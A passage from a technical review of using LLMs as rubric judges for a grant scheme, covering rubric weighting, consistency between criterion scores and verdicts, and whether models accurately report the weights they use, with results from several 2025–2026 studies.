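A rules engine applies unusual and conventional rules in the same way. Suppose the people running the scheme decide that plans for rapid growth should get a lower score for local benefit, because they want to support shops that stay small. An LLM may still favour growth, because it was trained on a great deal of writing about business, most of which treats growth as a success.

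*Absurd World* reports failures of this kind even on small tasks with complete rules. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* reports that models sometimes ignored the new premise and answered from what they had learned, and sometimes relied on the premise too heavily. In the grant scheme, the first error would leave growth scores unchanged, while the second might lower the score of any business that mentioned hiring a second employee.

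LLMs have learned associations with the numbers on a scale, and these can affect their scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested LLMs as judges by reversing the numbers of a rubric, a written scoring guide, without changing the definition of each level, so that "excellent" might be 1 instead of 5. It then converted the new scores back to the original scale and compared them with the old ones. Because judges' scores also vary from run to run, the baseline was the agreement between two ordinary runs. Agreement after the reversal did not exceed this baseline in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. The reversal affected every judge, to varying degrees.

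This result dates from November 2026, so the problem persists in newer models. An organisation can avoid this particular problem by using high numbers for good applications. There is no such easy fix when the policy itself is unusual, so the organisation should test its unusual criteria most heavily.

### Whether "need counts for 50%" makes need count for 50%

G5 multiplies the score for need by exactly 0.5, but an LLM that returns only a verdict or a total may never do this multiplication. The grader in *Taming Variability* had stated weights of 0.60 for correctness, 0.20 for faithfulness, 0.15 for completeness and 0.05 for clarity, but it returned only one overall score, and in such a design the weights are just another written instruction.

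Developers can train a model to follow priorities given as percentages. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) puts instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before each request and trains the model to adjust its answers accordingly.

For models without such training, the best evidence concerns one medical trade-off. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) told models how much worse it was to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, a consistent decision-maker refers any patient whose chance of needing emergency care exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. They asked each model to estimate that chance in 1,248 case descriptions, and in separate queries asked for its decision under seven such harm ratios. They then calculated which ratio best explained the decisions. This ratio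 is a revealed weight, meaning one estimated from a model's decisions over many cases.

The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratios closely when they reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to the ratio with reasoning switched off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the ratio was extreme. Somewhat older models did worse in the diagnosis study by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, where GPT-5 adjusted in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

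Stating a number can therefore work well with a capable model, at least for one trade-off between two errors. The result may not apply to the grant scheme, which has three weights and no correct probability to compare with a threshold. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) described a lender's past weighting to five models, and the models' loan decisions moved only slightly towards it.

An organisation can also take the weights out of the prompt. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes a design in which an LLM answers yes or no for each criterion separately, and ordinary arithmetic combines the answers. The calculation then applies a weight of 0.5 exactly, although the LLM's judgements can still be wrong.

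### JudgeProfile: rubrics, new weights and fine-tuning compared

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of these methods. It covers 21 LLM judges, each of which chose the better of two responses to the same question, for 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources. In separate queries, the judges also decided which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They compared each pair on each attribute twice, once with the responses in each order, which took 182.7 million queries.

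They then estimated how much each attribute mattered to each judge, using a logistic model:

Pr(the judge chooses A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which response has more of one attribute, and each w is that attribute's weight. The term b allows for a general tendency to choose A, and σ converts the total into a probability. The formula predicted about 82% of the judges' choices. Cao and colleagues stress that the weights describe behaviour, not the computation inside the model.

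The judges often agreed about the attributes and still chose different winners. In one example, a user asked for the best home workout. One response advised seeing a doctor or a trainer, and the other listed exercises. All 19 judges found the list more specific, but they split 8 to 11 on which response was better. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attributes overall. Agreement was lower on some of the attributes that mattered most, such as factual accuracy (64.2%). Each judge's attribute weights were stable when fitted to different halves of the data, but the weights differed considerably between judges. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

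To steer the judges, the researchers kept the attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to reference labels, most of which recorded people's preferences. On pairs held back for testing, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of this gain came from one source with obvious differences in style, and without it the average gain was 3.99 points. Reweighting can also replace good judgements with worse ones. On one source, JudgeBench, Kimi-K3 agreed with 93.5% of the labels by itself and 80.5% after reweighting.

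For four of the judges, the researchers compared reweighting with a rubric that named the six attributes with the largest weights, and with a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small number of parameters. The table shows the percentage of agreement with the reference labels.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
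| Rubric with six criteria | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| Reweighting, same six attributes | 68.6 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per source | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per source | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |

With few labels, fine-tuning made two of the four judges slightly worse, while reweighting improved all of them. With all 35,156 labelled pairs, fine-tuning did best on the three Qwen models. An organisation with a few hundred past decisions should therefore try reweighting first, and one with tens of thousands may do better by fine-tuning.

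The rubric helped every judge, but not always by moving its weights towards the target. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy rose by three points while the similarity between its weights and the target weights fell from 59 to 54 out of 100. The similarity rose for the other three judges. The original attribute comparisons predicted all four judges' choices less well once the judges had the rubric. The rubric may have changed how the judges assessed the attributes as well as how much weight they gave each one. The researchers can't tell, because they didn't ask about the attributes again with the rubric in the prompt.

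Cao and colleagues conclude that rubrics give no direct control over weights. Their data support this, but the rubric listed its criteria without percentages, so the experiment did not test an instruction like "need counts for 50%". The four judges are also fairly small models, and a larger one might follow a rubric more closely.

Direct reweighting is simple in the grant scheme, where the organisation already knows the weights it wants. If the board swaps the weights for the plan and local benefit, the total for the award holder with scores of 7, 5 and 4 falls from 5.8 to 5.7 (3.5 + 1.0 + 1.2). Software can recalculate every stored application this way without rerunning a model.

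### New policies in plain language

Changing a number is quick in either design, but an LLM is faster to update when the change needs new facts or concepts. If floods hit the region and the board decides to be lenient with affected businesses, the engine can't apply that decision until someone adds a field to the form, defines "affected" and writes the rules. An LLM that already receives the whole application can start applying the board's instruction the same day.

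In the medical study, GPT-5-mini had been missing many emergencies. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues then told it, in one sentence, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. They did not retrain the model or write any medical rules. The share of emergencies it identified rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

An LLM can also apply the purpose of a rule when its wording would allow what the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose a 27-year-old founder with a project costing 120,000 sets up two companies and requests 60,000 for each. Under the new limit of 75,000, the engine finds both eligible. If the prompt explains that the limit exists to reduce the money at risk with inexperienced founders, an LLM that receives both applications could recognise that they are for one project.

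The same latitude could hurt an applicant who has done nothing wrong. Two sisters with separate businesses might each request 60,000, and a model could treat them as one founder evading the limit. The organisation would have to decide whether the model should refuse such applications or only flag them, and then test that instruction on both honest and evasive applicants.

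## Whether the overall decision follows from the model's own criterion scores

Suppose an LLM assesses the grant applicant with the national award. It returns scores of 7 for need, 5 for the plan and 4 for local benefit, and then recommends a grant. Under the scheme's weights, the total is 5.8, below the threshold of 6.0, so the recommendation contradicts the model's own scores. This can't happen in the rules engine, where G5 to G7 calculate the result from the scores. An LLM generates the recommendation as more text, and nothing forces that text to be consistent with the scores.

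A short program can find contradictions between the model's criterion scores and its overall decision by recalculating the total from those scores. Even if it finds none, the scores may be wrong or may have played no part in the decision.

### Consistent, correct and faithful scores

Scores are consistent with a decision if applying the scheme's formula to them gives that decision. They are correct if they match the scores competent assessors would give, and faithful if they actually produced the decision.

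The model could remove the contradiction by returning 8 for need instead of 7. The total would then be 6.3, and the grant would follow from the scores. But if a panel of assessors would give this applicant a 7, the new score is wrong. If the model would have recommended a grant whatever number it wrote for need, the score is also unfaithful. Neither problem can be detected from the output alone. Asking for the recommendation first makes it easier for the model to fit the scores to it, because the recommendation is in the model's input when it generates each score. Asking for the scores first doesn't rule this out, since the application itself may already have made the model likely to recommend a grant.

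A recommendation that is inconsistent with the scores can also be better than the one they imply. The award holder may have a strength that none of the three criteria covers, and a human assessor who noticed it might want to depart from the formula. The organisation has to decide whether to allow such departures and whether to require a reason for them.

### Cochrane's questions and LogiMed-RoB

The most detailed test of consistency uses a procedure from medicine. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical research, asks its assessors to judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased a result. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes its current tool, RoB 2. Assessors answer factual "signalling questions", such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting, in five domains: randomisation,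 deviations from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement, and selective reporting. Some questions apply only after certain answers to earlier ones. In each domain, a published map links every combination of answers to a proposed verdict of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The overall verdict is normally the worst of the five.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, used this tool to build a benchmark called LogiMed-RoB. Its main part contains 626 expert assessments of results from 201 trials, with 22 questions in each. Ten LLMs answered the questions and also gave their own verdicts. The researchers then put each model's answers through the map and compared the map's verdicts with the model's. They call the rate of agreement logical fidelity:

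logical fidelity = domain verdicts that match the map's output for the model's own answers ÷ all domain verdicts

This measures only consistency. A model that answered every question wrongly would still score 100% if its verdicts followed from its wrong answers.

The table gives results for six of the models, in per cent. The first column is the share of conditional questions that the model answered or skipped as its earlier answers required. The last column is the share of assessments with no deviation at any stage.

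| Model | Conditional questions | Domain verdicts (logical fidelity) | Overall verdict | Whole assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.88 | 87.61 | 99.64 | 45.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.85 | 83.90 | 94.24 | 38.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.20 | 79.22 | 100.00 | 29.94 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.34 | 78.65 | 96.17 | 23.80 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.01 | 79.99 | 100.00 | 18.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.18 | 60.10 | 100.00 | 0.00 |

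The overall verdict was easy to reach because the prompt listed the five domain verdicts and the model only had to combine them. Most of the contradictions arose one step earlier, between the answers and the domain verdicts.

### Why fewer than half of the assessments were consistent

Huang and colleagues call the drop from 98.88% to 45.13% a catastrophic "error compounding effect". Multiplication explains nearly all of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fidelity in the five domains was 95.1%, 58.5%, 87.9%, 97.5% and 99.1%. If lapses in different domains were independent, all five verdicts would be consistent in this share of assessments:

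0.951 × 0.585 × 0.879 × 0.975 × 0.991 ≈ 0.47

The observed share was 46.75%. Most of the shortfall comes from one domain, deviations from the intended treatment. If fidelity in that domain were perfect and nothing else changed, the product would be about 81%.

The benchmark is also most open to doubt in that domain. In one of the paper's examples, patients and staff knew who was getting the new treatment. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that no deviations arose because of the trial and that the data had been analysed appropriately, and gave a verdict of "low risk". According to Huang and colleagues, the map requires "some concerns". But in its full guidance, Cochrane (2019) counts only deviations that arose because of the trial, were inconsistent with its protocol and influenced the outcome. Cochrane's training slides also give "low risk" for the second half of this domain when the analysis is appropriate.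 The model's verdict therefore looks right, and the benchmark's version of the map may contain a specification error, as RuleArena's tax program did. The error can't be very widespread, though, because agreement with the published expert verdicts rose from 56.1% to 67.5% when Huang and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts in this domain with the map's.

In a second example, the model found "some concerns" in four domains and gave an overall verdict of "high risk". Huang and colleagues count this as a violation because no single domain was worse than "some concerns". The official tool allows this verdict if the concerns together substantially lower confidence in the result. Only 2 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 554 overall verdicts broke the benchmark's rule.

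The verdict from Cochrane's map is only a proposal. Higgins and colleagues tell assessors to check it, change it where they think fit and give their reasons. An expert who changed the verdict would lose marks for consistency on LogiMed-RoB. But this is a weak defence of the models, because the contradictory domain verdict printed in the paper comes with no reason for departing from the map.

The models also had to reproduce the map from training, because the prompts in the paper explain how to answer each question but don't include it. An organisation could remove this disadvantage, as the grant scheme would by including the weights and the funding line in its prompt.

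Huang and colleagues ran each model once and left out replies their software could not read. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this removed 72 of the 626 assessments, so its true rate for whole assessments could be anywhere from 40% to 51%, depending on what those replies contained. Neither figure would change the conclusion that these models often gave verdicts that didn't follow from their own answers, though newer models have since overtaken all of them.

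### Taking the verdict from the map

If the model's answers are better than its verdicts, an organisation can keep the answers and calculate the verdict from them. Huang and colleagues tested this on eight of the models. The table shows the percentage of domain verdicts that matched the experts'.

| Model | Model's own verdict | Map applied to the model's answers | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
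| Qwen3 32B | 34.85 | 58.35 | 23.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.77 | 57.66 | 20.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.43 | 66.55 | 20.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.22 | 66.20 | 4.98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.21 | 69.11 | 4.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.93 | 70.82 | 2.89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.11 | 51.47 | 0.36 |
| GPT 5.1 | 55.35 | 55.45 | 0.10 |

The paper summarises the improvement as 2 to 24%, but two of the eight models gained less than half a point. The three large gains were in models whose own verdicts were poor. Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain came from the deviations domain, and the map made it about one point worse in the randomisation domain.

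The results in the middle column are consistent by construction, but the best of them is about 71%. The rest of the gap comes mainly from errors in the answers, and partly from experts who departed from the map or read an ambiguous trial report differently. Similarly, having a program calculate the total in the grant scheme would remove every contradiction between the scores and the decision, but it would not make the scores correct.

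A supporting quotation gives less assurance than it seems to, because a model can pick the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In a separate part of LogiMed-RoB, models answered 1,048 questions from an older version of Cochrane's tool, giving a verdict for each and picking the sentences that justified it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro picked nearly the same sentences as the experts, its verdict was still wrong 18.6% of the time. For Baichuan M2, a medical model, the rate was 40.1%.

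The opposite finding, that 35.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were "blind guesses", is much weaker. Huang and colleagues count a correct verdict as a blind guess if the sentences the model chose don't closely match the experts'. They divide the number of sentences that both chose by the number that either chose, and require at least 0.8. A model that chooses the experts' one sentence and adds another gets 0.5, so its correct verdict counts as a blind guess. In the paper's example, which asked about missing data, the experts' sentence gave the number of patients to recruit. The model's two sentences described how the analysis handled missing data, and they seem more relevant. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 3.1% at 0.1 and 46.5% at 0.9.

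### Criteria that leave the outcome open

Cochrane's map assigns a verdict to every set of answers. Many prompts only list criteria, so a decision can't follow from the scores, however accurate they are. Suppose the grant prompt listed only need, plan and local benefit as criteria, and set 6 as the minimum overall score for funding. Scores of 7, 5 and 4 give an overall score of 5.8 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but 6.3 with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and both sets of weights fit the prompt.

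The organisation can settle this case without fixing exact weights. If it requires only that each criterion's weight be between 0.2 and 0.5, the highest possible total for these scores is 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.8, so the grant is refused under every permitted weighting.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call a verdict "silent value completion" if it depends on such a missing assumption and the model doesn't state it. In their benchmark, TradeoffBench, models choose the better of two responses judged on five pass-or-fail criteria. In the first test, the prompt listed which response was better on each criterion, so the models had no responses to read or score. A response could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on at least one, the correct answer was "underdetermined". The prompt prohibited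 weights, priorities and majority votes.

Six open-weight models took this test without extended reasoning. All six were right on all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 ties. On the 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, they named a winner anyway, at rates from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B). When the labels of the two responses were swapped, the models still picked the same response in 577 cases. It was always the response that had won more criteria, although the prompt had ruled out deciding by majority vote.

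Reasoning before answering nearly eliminated these violations. In a related test that covered every possible combination, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicting criteria.

A different problem arises when the prompt never states the rule. GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, had to read the responses and assess the criteria itself. When the prompt stated the rule, it named no winner in any of 400 trials on conflicting pairs. Without the rule, it named one in 176 trials (44%), although its own scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of those replies, it gave no reason why one criterion should outweigh another. The two prompts also asked for different reply formats, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference. Still, an organisation that lists criteria without weights should expect the model to supply a trade-off, often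 without mentioning it.

The same paper shows that a model's verdict can follow from its own scores even when those scores disagree with human judgments. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of chatbot responses on which four human raters had all found the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Given the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid replies, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Each of these verdicts followed from the model's own scores, which contained no conflict. The models may have assessed the responses differently from the raters, or produced scores that fitted a preferred winner. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

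People's scores and verdicts are closely tied as well. When a rater's own scores all favoured one response, the rater chose the other response overall in only 16 of 2,707 cases, or 0.6%. When the average scores of the other three raters were used instead, the figure was 28.8%. Raters may see different strengths in the same response, or they may choose a favourite and score the criteria to match. So agreement between a human assessor's scores and verdict does not prove that the scores are faithful either.

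Declaring a range of weights, as in the grant example, settles more cases but is somewhat less accurate. Pan and colleagues tried this on 30,425 comparisons in which people had rated two chatbots on four criteria and named an overall winner. The strict rule, which allows no trade-offs, decided 78.0% of them. Allowing each criterion a weight between 0.2 and 0.4 raised this to 80.5%. Where people had picked a winner, the strict rule disagreed with them in 0.9% of the cases it decided, and the weight range disagreed with them in 3.9% of the cases it added. An organisation could use such a range to decide the clearer conflicts and send the rest to a person.

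### Scoring each criterion separately

Whether the scores are independent judgements may depend on how the organisation asks for them. When an LLM scores all three criteria in one reply, the 7 for need is already in its input when it generates the score for the plan. A high score on one criterion could therefore raise the others, which psychologists call a halo effect in human raters. If each criterion has a separate call, the other scores aren't in the input, so the model can't adjust the plan score to match the score for need or to reach a particular total.

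Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, built this approach into an open-source program. It makes one call per criterion, requires a short explanation with each answer, and calculates the total itself. If all the weights are positive, the formula is:

total = sum of (weight × value) ÷ sum of the weights

Each value lies between 0 and 1, so the award holder's scores become 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and the total is 0.58.

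The model may also answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the organisation has to choose how to handle the missing score. It could skip the criterion, which removes its weight from both sums. If the award holder had sent no business plan, the total would then be (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4) ÷ 0.7 = 0.61, which is above the line, so leaving out a mediocre plan would win the grant. If the organisation counted the missing score as zero instead, the total would be 0.43. The arithmetic is exact in both cases, but only counting the score as zero discourages applicants from withholding weak documents.

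Separate calls have disadvantages too. Each call normally includes the whole application, so confident prose can still raise all three scores. Each call also runs without the others' results, so the same weakness may be penalized twice. If a founder has no paying customers, the scores for the plan and local benefit may both fall for that reason, whereas a single reply could account for the overlap.

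Autorubric follows earlier research in preferring separate calls and doesn't test them directly against joint scoring. Rao and Callison-Burch tested how well the program's scores matched reference labels on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Some conversations mixed good and bad qualities, such as a natural style with false statements, to expose a judge that relied on one general impression. Gemini 3 Flash judged factual accuracy correctly in 87% of conversations. On the four graded criteria, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Scoring the award holder one point too high on any criterion would win them the grant.

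### The comparison with decision models

The same two researchers later tested three inexpensive LLMs, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). They used 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven public benchmarks with human judgements. The texts included chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. The LLMs judged one criterion at a time on 19 September 2026 and whole rubrics on 27 September.

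The main purpose was to compare the LLMs with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. An organisation that used one to score applications would have to calculate the decision from the scores, so the decision could not contradict them. The researchers tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. They compared each with three LLMs on nine sets of texts, making 27 comparisons per model. The table shows how many of these found a statistically significant difference in accuracy.

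| Decision model | LLMs score criteria separately: ahead / behind | LLMs score whole rubric: ahead / behind |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4 / 4 | 4 / 3 |
| Decider | 8 / 5 | 8 / 6 |

Scoring criteria separately therefore gave the LLMs no clear advantage over the decision models, and it cost more. Judging whole rubrics instead cut costs by about 45% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but by less than a fifth for DeepSeek, perhaps because an intermediary sent its requests to different suppliers. Across the two methods, the LLMs cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models.

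This is indirect evidence about separate scoring. The two sets of runs were eight days apart and used undated model names, so an unannounced update could have hidden a difference or created one. The comparison also measures accuracy on single criteria and doesn't show whether the scores for one text rose and fell together, as they would under a halo effect. An organisation could test for this by scoring the same few hundred applications jointly and separately. Separate calls may be worth the extra cost if the scores for need and plan are much more closely correlated in the joint replies than in the assessors' scores, and scoring separately reduces that correlation.

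The judges made the same mistakes as one another under both methods. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's most confident wrong answers on graded criteria and checked how the LLMs had answered. With separate scoring, 96.0% of the LLMs' verdicts repeated Jev's error, compared with about 50% if errors were independent. With whole rubrics, 96.8% did. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 88.1%. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that a score is correct.

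Some of these shared errors went in the same direction. Human raters placed the learners' essays in the top two levels in 36.3% of their judgements, while Jev and the three LLMs each did so in at most 4.2%. If an LLM scored every grant criterion half a point too low, every total would be too low by the same amount. Applicants who deserved between 6.0 and 6.5 would then lose their grants, even though each refusal followed exactly from the LLM's scores.

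## Whether the weights a model states are the weights it uses

A refused applicant may want to know how much the business plan counted. In the rules engine, G5 multiplies every plan score by 0.3. An LLM can also state a weight when asked, but it may only be repeating the one in its prompt. A decision consistent with the stated weights doesn't show that the model used them, because many weightings can lead to the same decision. To check a stated weight, the organisation has to estimate the revealed weight from many decisions.

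### Estimating weights from decisions

Psychologists use this method to study human experts and call it policy capturing. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977), a review of research on judgement and choice, has a separate heading for it.

In the grant scheme, a tester could invent pairs of eligible applicants, give the model each applicant's scores for need, plan and local benefit, and ask which of the two should get the grant. The scores have to vary independently, so that high need goes with a weak plan as often as with a strong one. Each pair should appear twice, with the order reversed, in case the model favours whichever applicant comes first. A logistic regression then finds the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable:

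Pr(the model chooses A) = σ(b + c₁ × need + c₂ × plan + c₃ × local benefit)

Here "need" is A's score on need minus B's, and the other two criteria are defined the same way. The symbols b and σ mean the same as in the formula Cao and colleagues fitted to LLM judges, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose the regression returns coefficients of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, and b is zero. Dividing each coefficient by their sum, 2.0, gives the revealed weights.

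| | Need | Plan | Local benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fitted coefficient | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Revealed weight | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

An applicant might score two points higher than a rival on need, two points lower on plan and the same on local benefit. Under the stated weights, this applicant is ahead by 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 and should win. The fitted coefficients instead give 0.6 × 2 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.6, and σ(−0.6) is about 0.35. The model therefore chooses this applicant only about 35% of the time, and a letter telling the loser that need counted for half would be false.

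The size of the coefficients matters as well as their shares, because larger coefficients mean that the model follows its weights more consistently. If the model used the stated weights and the coefficients still added up to 2.0, they would be 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the better applicant would win 69% of the time. If all three were twice as large, the better applicant would win 83% of the time. In their study of medical diagnosis, Yamin and colleagues explain that choices alone can't separate strong preferences from low noise, so only the ratios between coefficients can be read as weights.

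A small test can easily miss a difference like this. If the score differences are spread evenly from −2 to 2, the gap between 0.9 and 0.6 is only about 1.2 standard errors with 100 pairs, which could easily happen by chance. With 1,000 pairs, the gap is almost four standard errors.

A criterion's weight also differs from its effect on a particular decision, which is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicants' scores. If one applicant is four points ahead on local benefit and the other is one point ahead on plan, local benefit contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 in favor of the first and plan contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in favor of the second. Local benefit decides this case despite having the smallest weight, so a truthful explanation to the losing applicant would name it.

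### Random weights trained into GPT-4o

If a model states the same weights its prompt gives, it may have copied them. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) ruled this out by training random weights into OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini without stating those weights to the models.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were using.

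The researchers asked each model, ten times per character, how heavily it was weighting each attribute, and averaged the answers. They asked in separate conversations from those in which the models made their choices, so the models couldn't infer the weights from those choices. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
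|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights in use | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights in use and reported weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights in use and reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The original models had never learned Macbeth's tastes, so their near-zero correlations show that common sense could not have produced the trained models' reports. Those correlations do not measure how well an ordinary LLM reports its own weights.

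To train the models to report their weights accurately, Plunkett and colleagues showed them the intended weights of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. The models might have learned only how to report weights that fine-tuning had put there, so the researchers also tested them on 100 new characters for whom fine-tuning had set no weights. Choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, depended on whatever the model already associated with him. For these characters, training on reports raised the correlation between stated and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. Every decision was a choice between two options with five numerical attributes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would extend to a decision based on a ten-page application.

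A correlation of 0.75 is also unimpressive here, because half the weights in this experiment were likely to be negative and a model could score higher by knowing only their signs. If the weights were spread evenly over the range, a model that reported +100 for every attribute it liked and −100 for every one it disliked would have a correlation of about 0.87 with the true weights. In the grant scheme every weight is positive, so the direction is already known. The applicant wants to know whether need counted for 50% or 30%, and these correlations are weak evidence that a model could answer that.

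### Replication on Qwen and Gemma

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on open-weight models. Dillon Plunkett worked on both papers, so the replication is not fully independent. The researchers could read the probability of each answer. This made the estimates more precise, because a 98% preference for one option counted for more than a 52% preference.

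Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on the choices of 100 characters. Models of every size learned to choose much as intended, with correlations of around 0.9 between the intended weights and the weights in use. Only the largest began to report the new weights accurately. In the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reports and choices became negative, so they tended to report the reverse of what they did. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.

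Accurate reports also came late. After adjusting the training settings for the largest model, the researchers measured it at two stages:

| Training steps | Intended weights and weights in use | Weights in use and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At 1,000 steps, the model made most of its choices as intended, but its reports were nearly useless. An organisation that fine-tuned a model on past decisions could stop training at such a point without knowing it, because it would get good results if it tested only the decisions.

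Google's Gemma-4 models did not show the same delay. In 15 training runs with different settings, only runs of the larger model, with 31 billion parameters, combined good choices with accurate reports. In every other run with good choices, the correlation between reports and choices was 0.3 or lower. Some runs of the larger model also gave poor reports.

In most of the Qwen results, the model answered without reasoning first. In one run with reasoning switched on, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. This is encouraging for organisations that let their models reason, but a single run is weak evidence.

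Neither paper establishes how accurate reports arise from asking alone. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states, and that accurate answers can't prove this. They accept that Plunkett and colleagues had strong controls against guessing from the prompt. But they note, as the original paper does, that fine-tuning might have stored a description of the new preferences along with the preferences themselves. (Atkinson and colleagues also looked for differences inside the networks.)

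An organisation can use an accurate report whatever its origin, but the origin affects how long the report stays accurate. If a model answers from a stored description of how it decides, further training could change its decisions without updating that description. The Qwen model at 1,000 steps shows that decisions and reports can diverge in this way.

### The attribute a model names

Most organisations will use a model without training it to report its weights. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested four such models, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In one subject the options were drugs, rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the aim was the best outcome for patients after five years. The other two subjects were public policies and software.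 Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off.

For every model and subject, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to choices on 400 problems and used it to predict choices on 100 new ones. They also calculated which attribute contributed most to each predicted choice, and called it the driver. The models had to name the most important attribute along with each choice. The table shows percentages averaged over the three subjects.

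| Model | Choice predicted: without / with reasoning | Named attribute was the driver: without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 / 85.5 | 69.5 / 78.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4 / 81.5 | 60.3 / 69.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6 / 80.2 | 47.8 / 63.5 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1 / 65.3 | 56.3 / 43.6 |

Across all eight settings, the regression predicted 80.4% of choices, so the models had fairly stable priorities. The attribute a model named was the one that drove its choices in 61.0% of cases. Reasoning improved the match between named and driving attributes in every model except Ministral, where "with reasoning" meant using a separately trained version.

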